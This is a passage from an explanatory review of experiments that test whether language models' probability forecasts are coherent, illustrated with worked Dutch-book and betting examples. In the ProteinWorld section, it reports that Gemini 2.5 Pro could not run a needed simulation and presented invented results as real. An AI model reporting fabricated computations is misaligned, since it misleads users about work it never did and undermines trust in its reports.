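Other changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when it was told how many of the 60 past returns fell into each range, but much less coherent when it was told to count them itself, start from those proportions and then apply judgment. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a headline about the company raised it a lot. Answers to questions about the next day were significantly more coherent when the introduction mentioned forecasting the next three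 days than when it mentioned the next two.

### What the irrelevant notes test

Andrews and Sarkar also added a short note from the person asking. They tested seven notes, one at a time, on all 14 questions. In the first six, the person had drunk coffee that morning, had a phone battery at 70%, had invested 10 percent of their savings in the company, loved gambling, felt scared about the stock, or felt optimistic about it. In the seventh, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%".

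Most of the notes raised the arbitrage profit significantly, including the ones about the coffee and the phone battery. The notes about a gut feeling and optimism raised it most, and in the worst cases the profit grew about tenfold.

Each profit is calculated from the 14 answers that the model gave with the same note, so it measures whether those answers are consistent with each other. It doesn't show whether the note changed the model's forecasts, because that would require comparing these answers with the ones given without the note.

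A model's answers can be coherent within each session but inconsistent between sessions. Suppose the coffee note lowered the probability of a fall from 0.48 to 0.40 and shifted the other 13 answers to match. Both sets of answers would be coherent, so the arbitrage profit would be zero with or without the note. Yet a bettor could buy a claim on the fall at 0.40 in one session and sell it at 0.48 in another, for a profit of 0.04 per unit of stake. This would violate the law of one price, which the reported profits don't test.

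The notes made the answers in a single set disagree more with one another. A pull towards the number 70 would do that. For example, if mentioning the phone battery moved the probabilities of an event and its complement from 0.50 to 0.52 each, they would add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

The gut feeling is harder to interpret because its meaning changes with the question. The person is giving a 70 percent chance to a rise when the question is about a rise, and to no rise when the question is about the complement. A forecaster who gave this opinion even a little weight would move towards 0.7 both times, but in response to different evidence in the two sessions. Part of that increase might therefore not be incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar accept that some notes arguably carry information about the stock, but the notes about coffee and the phone battery carry none.

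### The same claim in two formats

Dragonevskiy tested the law of one price directly on four much smaller models: three from the Qwen2.5 series, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. The models judged claims about real things, such as capitals and the heights of mountains, and about invented ones. Dragonevskiy calculated each probability from the chances the model gave to "yes" and "no", or "true" and "false", as the start of its answer, rather than having it state a number.

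Each claim appeared in several formats, including a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. As with any two prices for one claim, the profit per unit of stake is half the gap between them. The results were:

| Model | Median profit, all main checks | Median profit on negation, Russian | Median profit on negation, English | Mean profit between the two formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
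| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

Dragonevskiy had committed in advance to the first column of results and planned to abandon the project if every median fell below 0.05. They all did, and Dragonevskiy reports this as a failure of the original hypothesis. Dragonevskiy presents the other columns as later exploration, which makes them less secure.

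A median can hide a fault because many of the checks, such as those on paraphrases and conjunctions, are easy to pass. On negation, the median profit from betting against the smallest model in Russian was close to the maximum of 0.5. A bettor reaches that maximum when a model is certain that a claim and its negation are both true, or certain that both are false.

For the smallest model, the mean profit of 0.151 between formats corresponds to a gap of 30 percentage points between the probabilities it gave the same claim in different formats. The gap exceeded 50 points for a quarter of the claims. Larger models did not always do better, since the model with 7 billion parameters did worse than the one with 3 billion.

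The largest model's coherence depended on the subject. In bets on negations and paraphrases, the median profit against it was zero for capitals and people's ages, but 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the model's probabilities being unstable for facts it is uncertain about.

That model was also nearly certain of almost everything it said, which helps explain its low overall median. A model that answers every question with a probability near 0 or 1 satisfies many rules automatically. For example, if it is certain of A and of B, it satisfies the rule linking them to "A and B" by being certain of that too. Dragonevskiy concludes that larger models seem more coherent partly because they are more confident.

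The gaps between formats call for caution for two reasons. The formats differ in both language and the kind of answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The method of reading off probabilities also failed several times. In one early run, the Cyrillic letter labelling an answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's apparent answers. A third format gave answers that barely correlated with the other two, and Dragonevskiy excluded it from these comparisons. The bets exposed these errors, which is a reason to use them, but a similar error that went undetected would look exactly like incoherence in the model.

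### Confidence in factual answers

Matta and colleagues used their set of tests, CoherenceBench, to measure how confident a model is that its own answer to a factual question is right. Their main model was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They compared its stated confidence with the probability it gave to "true" when asked to check the answer, and with the share of 16 attempts at the question that gave the same answer.

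The model almost always stated a confidence close to 1, even when it had given several different answers to the same question. Only one of those answers can be right, so the confidences should have added up to 1, but they added up to about 6 on average. The model stated each confidence after giving a different answer, so strictly the contexts differed. Still, the fact that a model has just given an answer is poor evidence that the answer is certain to be right.

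Matta and colleagues' best-known result uses two-step questions. An invented example is "Who is the mayor of the city where this author was born?" Telling the model the city first should make the question easier. Yet in 31 percent of cases, the model was less confident on the easier question, with confidence measured by the share of its attempts that matched.

This result is odd but not always incoherent. Suppose a model wrongly gives a 90 percent chance that the author was born in Paris, and knows who the mayor of Paris is. It will then be 90 percent confident in its answer to the full question. If it learns that the author was born in Lyon, and has little idea who the mayor of Lyon is, its confidence should fall. The two confidences concern different people, so one prior can produce both. Matta and colleagues treat the easier question as logically implied by the harder one, but this holds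 only if the model uses the correct city to answer the harder one. The 31 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on this kind of incoherence. The same objection applies to their check that confidence in the full question equals the product of the confidences in its two steps.

Their comparison of paraphrases avoids this problem, because the same fact answers both wordings. The share of matching attempts differed by 0.16 on average between two wordings. Chance could produce much of that with only 16 attempts, since the expected difference is about 0.14 if the true share is one half under both wordings. But in nine other models the spread across wordings was larger, from 0.25 to 0.68. And when Matta and colleagues increased the attempts from 4 to 16 in six models, the spread grew from 0.44 to 0.51, although more attempts should have reduced the noise.

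Asking one of the LLaMA models to think step by step brought its two-step answers 41 percent closer to the product rule but hardly changed its sensitivity to wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports more generally that methods for measuring confidence can be well calibrated but give unstable results when a prompt is reworded.

### Newer models on a harder rule

Several of the models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, which requires an event's probability to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely each explanation is. Potash scored the gaps between these two values directly instead of placing bets, although a bettor could exploit any such gap with called-off bets.

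In one example, news sources of varying reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. It is 0.114 if a certain newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, and the newspaper's track record implies a 0.258 chance that it is careful. The last three numbers imply the first, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash gave each model the same records in separate sessions, asked for one of these numbers at a time, and compared the model's direct answer for the probability of closure with the value implied by its other answers.

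OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came within 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points of coherence on average. The least coherent model was Claude Haiku 5.5, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near one half. Every model was almost perfectly coherent on simple problems that stated all the numbers. Most of the incoherence appeared in problems with verbal descriptions such as "usually" or claims with several parts.

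Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate contradictions that change with the wording from those that persist. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging over wordings would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps varied about as much, but around values other than zero, so averaging would still leave a contradiction. Even GPT-6.1 Sol had a small persistent error. These estimates rest on only 83 cases, so their margins of error are wide.

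Longer reasoning didn't improve coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and when rewording a question changed the amount of reasoning, the probabilities given after longer reasoning were no more coherent.

However, a large gap was a useful sign of error. In every model, answers with large gaps had two to five times the error of answers with small gaps, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth.

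### The full test

No one appears to have published the full common-prior test on a language model as of late 2026. The test would question a model in at least two context families that cut across each other, as the shirt colours and the clubs do in the footrace. It would then search for either one prior that fits every answer or a set of bets that are each acceptable by the model's answers but together lose money whatever happens.

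Each existing experiment covers part of the question. Andrews and Sarkar test many events in one kind of context at a time. Dragonevskiy compares contexts, but only those that should carry the same information. The conditional questions of Paleka and colleagues and of Potash introduce different evidence, but as a supposition inside the question, and with a single condition or set of explanations at a time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) follows one forecaster over time and calculates how much a bettor can extract when its present valuation differs from the one it expects to hold after an update.

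*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) is the closest theoretical match. It uses the no-trade theorems to test whether two predictors' reports could come from a common prior, given how often each pair of reports occurs together. To apply it to a single model, one would treat two families of contexts as the two predictors.

A smaller step would need no new data. Andrews and Sarkar already have GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the same 14 questions with and without the phone-battery note. They report a separate profit for each set of answers, but putting all 28 answers into one linear program would test the law of one price and the coherence of each set at once.

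## Do models stay coherent when the evidence changes?

A forecaster who conditions on one prior may change a probability a lot when news arrives, but can't expect beforehand that it will rise or fall on average. A forecaster who expects the news to raise the probability should raise it now. This is the martingale property, and it follows from the formula for conditioning.

Suppose exactly one of the reports E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ will arrive. For each report, conditioning gives P(A and Eᵢ) = P(Eᵢ) × P(A given Eᵢ). Event A can occur only together with one of the reports, so the left-hand sides add up to P(A), and

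P(A) = P(E₁) × P(A given E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(A given Eₙ).

Today's probability is therefore the average of the possible later ones, weighted by today's probabilities for the reports. In the footrace, an odd-numbered runner wins with probability 2/3 after "red" and 1/2 after "blue". The reports have probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, so the average is 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 3/5, which is the probability of an odd-numbered winner before anyone sees the shirt.

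The weights have to be the forecaster's own. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, and a forecaster starts out thinking every bias equally likely. The forecaster's probability of heads starts at 1/2 and will almost certainly rise. Someone who knows the coin's bias can predict the rise, but the forecaster can't, so the rise doesn't make the forecaster incoherent. A test that used only the news that actually arrived would wrongly count the forecaster's ignorance of the bias as incoherence.

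### A Dutch book over time

The philosopher David Lewis worked out how to bet against a forecaster who doesn't update by conditioning. As Lewis recounts in *Why conditionalize?* (1999), he first wrote up the argument as a course handout in 1972, because he assumed it was already well known. Paul Teller published it in 1973, giving Lewis full credit.

Suppose a model gives a new bridge a probability of 0.70 of opening on time. An inspection report is due, and the model thinks a favourable and an unfavourable report equally likely. It would give the bridge 0.80 after a favourable report and 0.40 after an unfavourable one, which average only 0.60. A bettor makes three trades:

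1. Before the report, the bettor sells the model a claim that pays 1 if the bridge opens on time. The price is 0.70.
2. Also before the report, the bettor buys from the model a contract that will pay whatever price the model puts on that claim once the report is out. The contract will pay 0.80 or 0.40, so its fair price is 0.60.
3. After the report, the bettor buys the claim back at the model's new price.

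| Bettor's cash | Favourable report | Unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the claim | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| Buys the contract | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Collects on the contract | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Buys the claim back | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The bettor has the claim back, so the profit no longer depends on whether the bridge opens on time. It doesn't depend on the report either, because the contract pays exactly what the claim costs to buy back. The bettor keeps the difference between the first two prices. If the model's first answer were too low instead of too high, the bettor would reverse every trade.

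The model can also lose if it gives one probability when supposing something and another after learning it. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reports that Lewis proved that any update rule other than conditioning allows a Dutch book in some situations. Suppose a model gives the bridge 0.80 when asked to imagine a favourable report, but only 0.70 when that report arrives. The bettor sells the model a claim on the bridge at 0.80, called off unless the report is favourable, and buys it back at 0.70 if it is. This earns 0.10 after a favourable report and nothing otherwise. If the model gives a favourable report a probability of 0.50, the bettor can also charge it 0.05 for a claim that pays 0.10 if the report is favourable. The bettor then makes 0.05 in both cases. The conditional check of Paleka and colleagues can't detect this fault, because it only tests the model's probabilities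 when it supposes the evidence.

Both books require the bettor to know in advance how the forecaster will respond to each report. A tester can learn this about a model from separate sessions.

### Must a rational person obey the rule?

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called *Reflection*. It requires your probability for an event today, supposing that you will give it 0.8 tomorrow, to be 0.8. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of tomorrow's possible ones. Lewis's trades guarantee a loss for anyone who violates this, but the principle has obvious exceptions.

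For example, suppose a driver has just parked on level 3 of a five-level car park. In a year she will have forgotten where she parked, and will give each level a probability of 1/5. A bettor can sell her a claim today for 1 that pays 1 if she parked on level 3, then buy it back next year for 0.20, for a profit of 0.80. Yet she hasn't made a mistake, and it would be absurd for her to doubt today where her car is.

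Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, concludes that rationality doesn't require Reflection and that the Dutch book argument for it is fallacious. If so, it is unclear why anyone should accept Lewis's argument for conditioning, which has the same form. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate good arguments of this kind from bad ones. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects that test as too strict because it rules out some cases of reasonable self-doubt.

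The car park case is much easier if we only ask whether one prior fits the answers. A prior that gives each level 1/5 fits both today's answer and next year's, because the driver will have less evidence next year. The bettor's profit depends on knowing that she parked on level 3. If she had parked elsewhere, a bettor following the same plan would have sold the claim for 0 and bought it back for 0.20. The plan gains 0.80 if she parked on level 3 and loses 0.20 if she parked on any of the other four levels, so its average gain under the prior is zero.

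The martingale property therefore applies only if the later evidence includes the earlier evidence. A tester can ensure this by repeating the whole first prompt in the second and adding the report. In a very long conversation, the oldest messages may drop out of the text that the model can process. The model is then in the driver's position, and a violation doesn't show that it is incoherent.

Drunkenness is a different kind of exception. A sober person may expect that after six drinks they will feel certain they can drive home safely. They are right not to feel certain now. But if they still have all their earlier evidence when drunk, and know about the drinks, the two opinions don't follow from one prior. A test should detect this mismatch, even though the sober person isn't being irrational.

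### How much a bettor can take

In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason and colleagues turn Lewis's argument into a measurement. A model is coherent for a given quantity and batch of data if its current prediction of the quantity equals the average of the predictions it would make after seeing the batch, weighted by its own probabilities for what the batch will contain. This definition doesn't require the model to contain an explicit prior, but it covers only one batch at a time, so a model can pass for one batch and fail for another.

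The possible loss depends on the *total variation distance* D between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. For the bridge, D is 0.10. Since a bettor could double the loss by doubling the stakes, Reason and colleagues require the model to always have enough money to cover the most it might owe on the contracts it has sold.

Suppose the model starts with wealth of 1 and the bettor makes Lewis's trades at size *a*. After the first two trades the model has 1 − *a*D, and once it sells the claim back, it may owe *a*. It can cover that debt only if *a* is at most 1/(1 + D), which limits the sure loss *a*D to D/(1 + D). For the bridge forecaster, this limit is 0.10/1.10, or about 9 percent of its wealth.

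No other set of bets can guarantee a larger loss. Let L be the sure loss. Every trade is fair by the model's prediction at the time, so the loss can come only from the disagreement between P and Q about the contracts traded before the data arrive. That disagreement is at most D times the difference between those contracts' highest and lowest total payments. Because debts must be covered, this difference is at most 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D).

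To compare models that react to data by different amounts, Reason and colleagues use an *incoherence ratio*, which divides the squared distance between P and Q by the average squared distance of the updated predictions from Q. Their distance measure also works for continuous quantities. For the bridge, P and Q differ by 0.10 and each possible updated prediction lies 0.20 from Q, so the ratio is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. A coherent model scores zero. Random noise in the updates increases the denominator and lowers the ratio, so anyone applying this measure to language models would need to allow for noise in the models' answers.

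A low ratio might be due to chance, so Reason and colleagues also provide a sequential test. In each round, the tester draws imaginary data from the model's own predictions, updates the model on them and records how its prediction moves. A bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 then bets that the next move will continue the average direction so far. If the model is coherent, these bets are fair, and the bettor's wealth has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the model incoherent as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If it never does, this doesn't prove that the model is coherent.

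Reason and colleagues tested Gaussian processes (which predict a curve from scattered points), models for tables of data, and small neural networks, but no language models. The exact Gaussian process, which updates by conditioning, never failed the test. One version or another of TabPFN, a neural network for tables, had the best predictive score on seven of eight datasets. But on every classification dataset, TabPFN's incoherence ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate.

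Incoherence also affected decisions. Experimenters often choose their next measurement by how much they expect it to reduce a prediction's uncertainty. Several formulas for this reduction agree if the model is coherent. Across eight approximate neural-network methods, two of these formulas disagreed on 26 to 80 percent of choices, depending on the method. The harm from such a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to its incoherence ratio.

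### Order and repetition

Some experiments on updating in language models change the prompt without adding evidence about the question. They may present the same facts in a new order or show the model its own earlier answers. Any fault they find is therefore not an overreaction or underreaction to new evidence.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, introduced the martingale property as a test of language models. They had models continue artificial sequences, such as coin flips. If every flip comes from the same coin, a model's prediction for the next flip should equal its average prediction for a much later flip, after it generates the flips in between. According to Madden (2025), *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, the predictions of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B drifted consistently, especially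 on longer sequences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worse than older models with less tuning.

Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.60 on the first flip. For the second flip, it gives heads 0.70 if the first was heads and 0.50 if it was tails. The average for the second flip is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the model's probability of heads rises on average after a flip sampled from its own predictions.

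A prior can still fit a model whose probabilities drift like this. A model that writes a sequence one item at a time gives every complete sequence a probability, the product of its successive probabilities, and these products form a prior over sequences. In the example, this prior gives heads 0.60 on the first flip and 0.62 on the second. The drift rules out only priors that give heads the same probability on both flips. To construct a Dutch book, a tester would also have to ask the model directly about the second flip before the first flip and get an answer other than 0.62.

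Changing the order of the evidence is a simpler case. If the flips come from one coin, listing them in a different order leaves the evidence unchanged, so by the law of one price the model's probabilities should stay the same. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models break this law, but argue that doing so often makes their predictions only slightly worse. They measure this by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened. They prove that the average excess loss from using one arbitrary order equals the excess loss of a predictor that averages over all orders, plus a penalty for not averaging.

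With 256 coin flips in the prompt, two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction compared with an exact Bayesian calculation. This is good evidence that the models forecast well, but it doesn't show that their probabilities come from one prior. For small errors, the extra log loss grows with the square of the error, while a bettor's profit grows in proportion to the error. Suppose the right probability of heads is 0.50, but a model gives 0.54 with the flips in one order and 0.46 with them in another. With either order, the model loses about 0.005 bits per prediction compared with the right probability. A bettor who buys a claim that pays 1 on heads at 0.46 and sells it at 0.54 makes 0.08 whether the next flip is heads or tails.

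Chlon and colleagues trace the effect to positional encoding, the signal that marks each word's position in the text. Restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variance between orders about 21-fold in the smaller Qwen model. Small networks they trained without positional encoding gave the same prediction in every order. But order often carries meaning, so removing positions isn't a general solution. In a task where the first example mattered most, restarting the numbers raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

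Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, told a model to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation and recorded its probability for each option at every step. On a common-sense question, the average probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78 percent of the time when asked directly and 50 percent of the time after repeated answering. Starting the list with five answers from separate sessions reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78 percent. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones reduced the drift further.

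A model can also satisfy the martingale property by repeating its first answer. Suppose it answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, then gives the same answer forever. Its probability of answering A jumps to 1 or 0, but the average stays at 0.6. If these numbers are supposed to express how likely A is to be correct, they shouldn't move, because the model's own guess adds no evidence. Testing for the law of one price detects this fault, which a test of the martingale property misses.

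The Dutch books in Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also concern unchanged evidence, although the work as a whole is about updating. They come in three kinds:

| Rule | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Extensionality | Two descriptions of one event get different probabilities |
| Monotonicity | An event gets a higher probability than a broader event that includes it |
| Normalization | The probabilities of an event and its complement don't add up to 1 |

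Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B on ten forecasting scenarios of each kind. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini, for instance, gave Russia a 60 percent chance of controlling at least 70 percent of Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80 percent chance of controlling at least 75 percent. When all the questions in a scenario shared one conversation, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios.

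The high rates in separate conversations probably overstate the problem. Any difference, however small, counts as a violation, so random variation between answers alone can cause one. Some of the paired descriptions also aren't equivalent. Nvidia's share price can dip under $100 during the day without closing below it, and a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

### How far the evidence should move an answer

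A model that updates too little can still satisfy the martingale property. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.50 that the bridge will open on time. It gives a favourable report a probability of 0.80 if the bridge will open on time and 0.20 if it won't. By Bayes' rule, it should move to 0.80 after a favourable report and 0.20 after an unfavourable one. If it moves only to 0.60 and 0.40, the average is still 0.50, so the trades from the first bridge example earn nothing.

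To exploit the weak update, a bettor must also bet on the report, at the probabilities the model gave for it:

| Bettor's trade | On time, favourable | On time, unfavourable | Late, favourable | Late, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1 claim on opening on time at 0.60, off unless favourable | +0.40 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Sells 0.40 of a claim on a favourable report at 0.80, off unless on time | −0.08 | +0.32 | 0 | 0 |
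| Buys 0.60 of a claim on a favourable report at 0.20, off unless late | 0 | 0 | +0.48 | −0.12 |
| Sells 0.44 of a claim on opening on time at 0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 | +0.22 | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

To test whether a model reacts strongly enough to evidence, a tester has to ask the model how likely that evidence would be under each possibility. Without those answers, a weak update after an inspection report still fits a prior under which such reports are not very informative.

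In coin-flipping experiments, the strength of the evidence is known. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that all the small open models they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 percent, even when the prompt described a different bias. Example flips influenced the models much more than the description did. As few as three flips improved the predictions significantly, but even 100 didn't remove the error entirely.

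Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through a sequence of 100 flips, from a 75 percent chance of heads to 25 percent. The predictions broadly followed a Bayesian update that gave older flips less weight. This discounting makes the order of the flips matter. Suppose a forecaster starts with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and discounts all earlier flips, including the imaginary ones, by 10 percent at each step. A head followed by a tail then leaves the probability of heads at 0.486, while a tail followed by a head leaves it at 0.514. This dependence on order is incoherent if the forecaster is certain that the coin never changes. But a prior that allows for a changing coin also gives recent flips more weight, and in this experiment the coin did change.

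Filbry and colleagues tested how strongly models update in a game of Twenty Questions with 40 target animals. They asked each model how likely each animal was to produce each answer, combined these numbers using Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the answers together. Without step-by-step reasoning, the two sets of probabilities soon diverged in all five models. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

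Both sides of the comparison come from the model, so this tests coherence and doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. But the calculation assumes that the answers are independent once we fix the animal. If a model is unsure whether an otter counts as aquatic, the same doubt affects both "Does it live in water?" and "Is it a land animal?", so multiplying the probabilities counts that doubt twice. Some of the divergence may therefore come from the independence assumption rather than from incoherence in the model.

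The second test, ProteinWorld, avoids this problem by supplying all the numbers. The prompt describes eight invented proteins, gives each a starting probability, and specifies how likely each experimental result is for each protein. In a smaller example with four proteins, the correct probabilities after one measurement were 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma without reasoning gave 0.643 and 0.357. It picked the right protein, but treated the evidence as favouring it by less than 2 to 1, when the correct ratio was 29 to 1. With reasoning, Gemma gave the correct probabilities.

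Filbry and colleagues also made a harder version, in which no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method but couldn't run one, and it reported invented results. In one case it gave a protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct value was about 0.261. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

These results show that models can update by the right amount when the prompt specifies the strength of the evidence and they have the tools to do the calculation. A user who pastes in a headline about a company doesn't specify how strong that evidence is, so the model has to estimate how much the headline should change its forecast.

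## When is a difference between contexts evidence and not incoherence?

Many differences between contexts are harder to classify as evidence or not than a company headline or a phone's battery level. Someone who asks "Will this stock crash tomorrow?" may be more likely to have heard a rumour than someone who asks "How will this stock do tomorrow?" If wording, language or role can be evidence, a model may be right to answer differently when one of them changes.

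Take a model that gives a stock a 0.40 chance of falling under one wording and 0.62 under another. This breaks the law of one price, but only if the two wordings carry the same information. If they don't, this prior produces both answers:

| | Stock falls | Stock doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wording 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Conditioning on the first wording gives 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, and conditioning on the second gives 0.31/0.50 = 0.62. A table like this exists for any pair of answers, and for any number of wordings, because mutually exclusive wordings form a single context family, and a single family always passes if the answers within each context are coherent.

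A difference in evidence between contexts could explain even the simplest Dutch book. When a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 in one session and its complement 0.5 in another, it has been asked a different question in each. Both answers are consistent with a single prior under which people tend to ask about an event when it is likely to happen. So every betting test across sessions, even one that supplies the same evidence in each, assumes that being asked a particular question is not itself evidence.

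We can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it is a faulty forecaster or a sound one with strange beliefs about where its prompts come from.

### What the tester has to assume

The same difficulty arises in laboratory experiments on people. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, prove that if subjects may believe anything about how the experimenter set things up, any behaviour can be consistent with correct updating, even behaviour that looks like overconfidence or clinging to an old opinion.

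Asking for a probability before the evidence arrives isn't enough to tell whether a later difference reflects evidence or incoherence. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, imagines an analyst who sees the starting belief of a large group of people and all their later beliefs, but not how they planned to respond to each report. If there are finitely many possible outcomes and the starting belief gives each a positive probability, any pattern of later beliefs fits Bayes' rule.

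For example, suppose a model gives a bridge a 0.50 chance of opening on time, then moves to 0.60 after one inspection report or 0.70 after another. No weighted average of 0.60 and 0.70 is 0.50. But perhaps the model also assigned a probability of 0.5 to a third report, which the tester never sent and which would have lowered its estimate to 0.35. If it assigned 0.25 to each of the other two, the average is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.50, which matches its initial probability.

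What one prior requires therefore depends on what the tester assumes about the model's view of the reports. Molavi compares three assumptions, two of them from earlier work:

| Assumption about the model's view of the reports | What one prior then requires |
|---|---|
| It gives every report in the test some chance, but may expect others too | An event that starts at probability 0 stays there |
| It thinks exactly the reports in the test are possible | The starting probability is a weighted average of the later ones, with every weight positive |
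| It also knows how often each report occurs | The starting probability is the average of the later ones at those frequencies |

The answers 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 pass only under the weakest assumption. If the answer of 0.60 were 0.40 instead, they would also pass under the second assumption, because 0.40 and 0.70 average to 0.50 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. They would pass under the third only if the less favourable report arrived two-thirds of the time.

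In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) concludes that testing Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many environments. That seems right for data on people's everyday behavior, but a tester who writes a model's prompts can do better. Shmaya and Yariv point out that updating becomes testable when the experiment restricts what subjects can believe about the information they receive, for instance by generating it during the session. A prompt could say that there are only two possible reports and give the chance of each. It could also say that a coin toss decided which of two wordings the model would see. A model that still answered 0.40 under one wording and 0.62 under the other would be treating the coin toss as evidence about the stock.

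Real users don't announce coin tosses, though. The announcement is part of the context, so a model might pass the test only when it is included.

### Why a perfect predictor of text has two prices

Language models first learn to predict text, and there is a simple argument that this alone makes their answers differ between contexts. Dragonevskiy considers a body of text by two authors who write equally often. One always asserts a certain claim, the other always denies it, and they tend to write in different styles.

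Suppose that 50 of 100 texts assert that a congestion charge reduced a city's traffic and 50 deny it. Of those that assert it, 40 are formal and 10 are casual, and of those that deny it, 10 are formal and 40 are casual. After a formal opening, a perfect predictor gives a probability of 40/50 = 0.8 that the text asserts the claim. After a casual opening, it gives 10/50 = 0.2.

In general, let ρ be the correlation between style and opinion, so that each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2. By Bayes' rule, the predictor's probability for the claim is (1 + ρ)/2 in one style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the other. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim at the lower price, sell it at the higher one and keep the difference, ρ (0.6 in the example), whether or not the charge reduced traffic.

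Dragonevskiy states the profit per claim traded, which is ρ. Dragonevskiy's experiments use the profit per unit of total stake, which is ρ/2, or 0.3 here.

The predictor simulates the texts correctly. Both answers follow by conditioning from one prior, the table of 100 texts. But they are probabilities that the text will assert the claim, and a user who asks whether the charge reduced traffic wants the probability that it did. If that user could just as easily have written casually, the style is not evidence about traffic, and 0.8 and 0.2 are incoherent as advice. The nearest coherent forecast gives 0.5 in both styles, so each answer is off by 0.3.

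Dragonevskiy accepts that conditioning on style isn't an error for a reader of the texts. The problem is a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need. More data won't fix it, because the theorem describes a predictor that has already learned the texts perfectly.

A user's style can sometimes be evidence about the facts. People who live in a Moscow suburb, for example, may tend to ask about it in Russian. But the right adjustment for language then depends on how users' language correlates with the facts, while the training texts show how authors' language correlates with their opinions. These correlations could differ a great deal, and training only on the texts would not lead a predictor to separate them.

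It is unclear how much of this holds for actual chatbots, since companies train them further after the text-prediction stage. The gaps that Dragonevskiy measured between formats fit the theorem, but Dragonevskiy concedes that noticing a match afterwards isn't a test. A better test would compare claims on which opinion varies with style to equally uncertain claims on which it doesn't, because the theorem predicts a gap only for the first kind.

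### One prior across roles

Holding the model's role fixed during a test, as Andrews advises, avoids some of these problems, but the role itself can affect how consistent the model is. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made a model's choices among goods much less consistent with any single set of preferences. If probabilities behave similarly, a coherence score applies only to the model in the role tested.

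It may also be hard to hold a role fixed. If the style of a question can make a model answer more like the people who usually write that way, an instruction to be a forecaster may produce one forecaster in formal English and another in casual Russian. A gap between formats would then come from a change of role that nobody asked for. The gap would still count against the model, because a user who wants a forecast has no reason to expect a different forecaster for each style.

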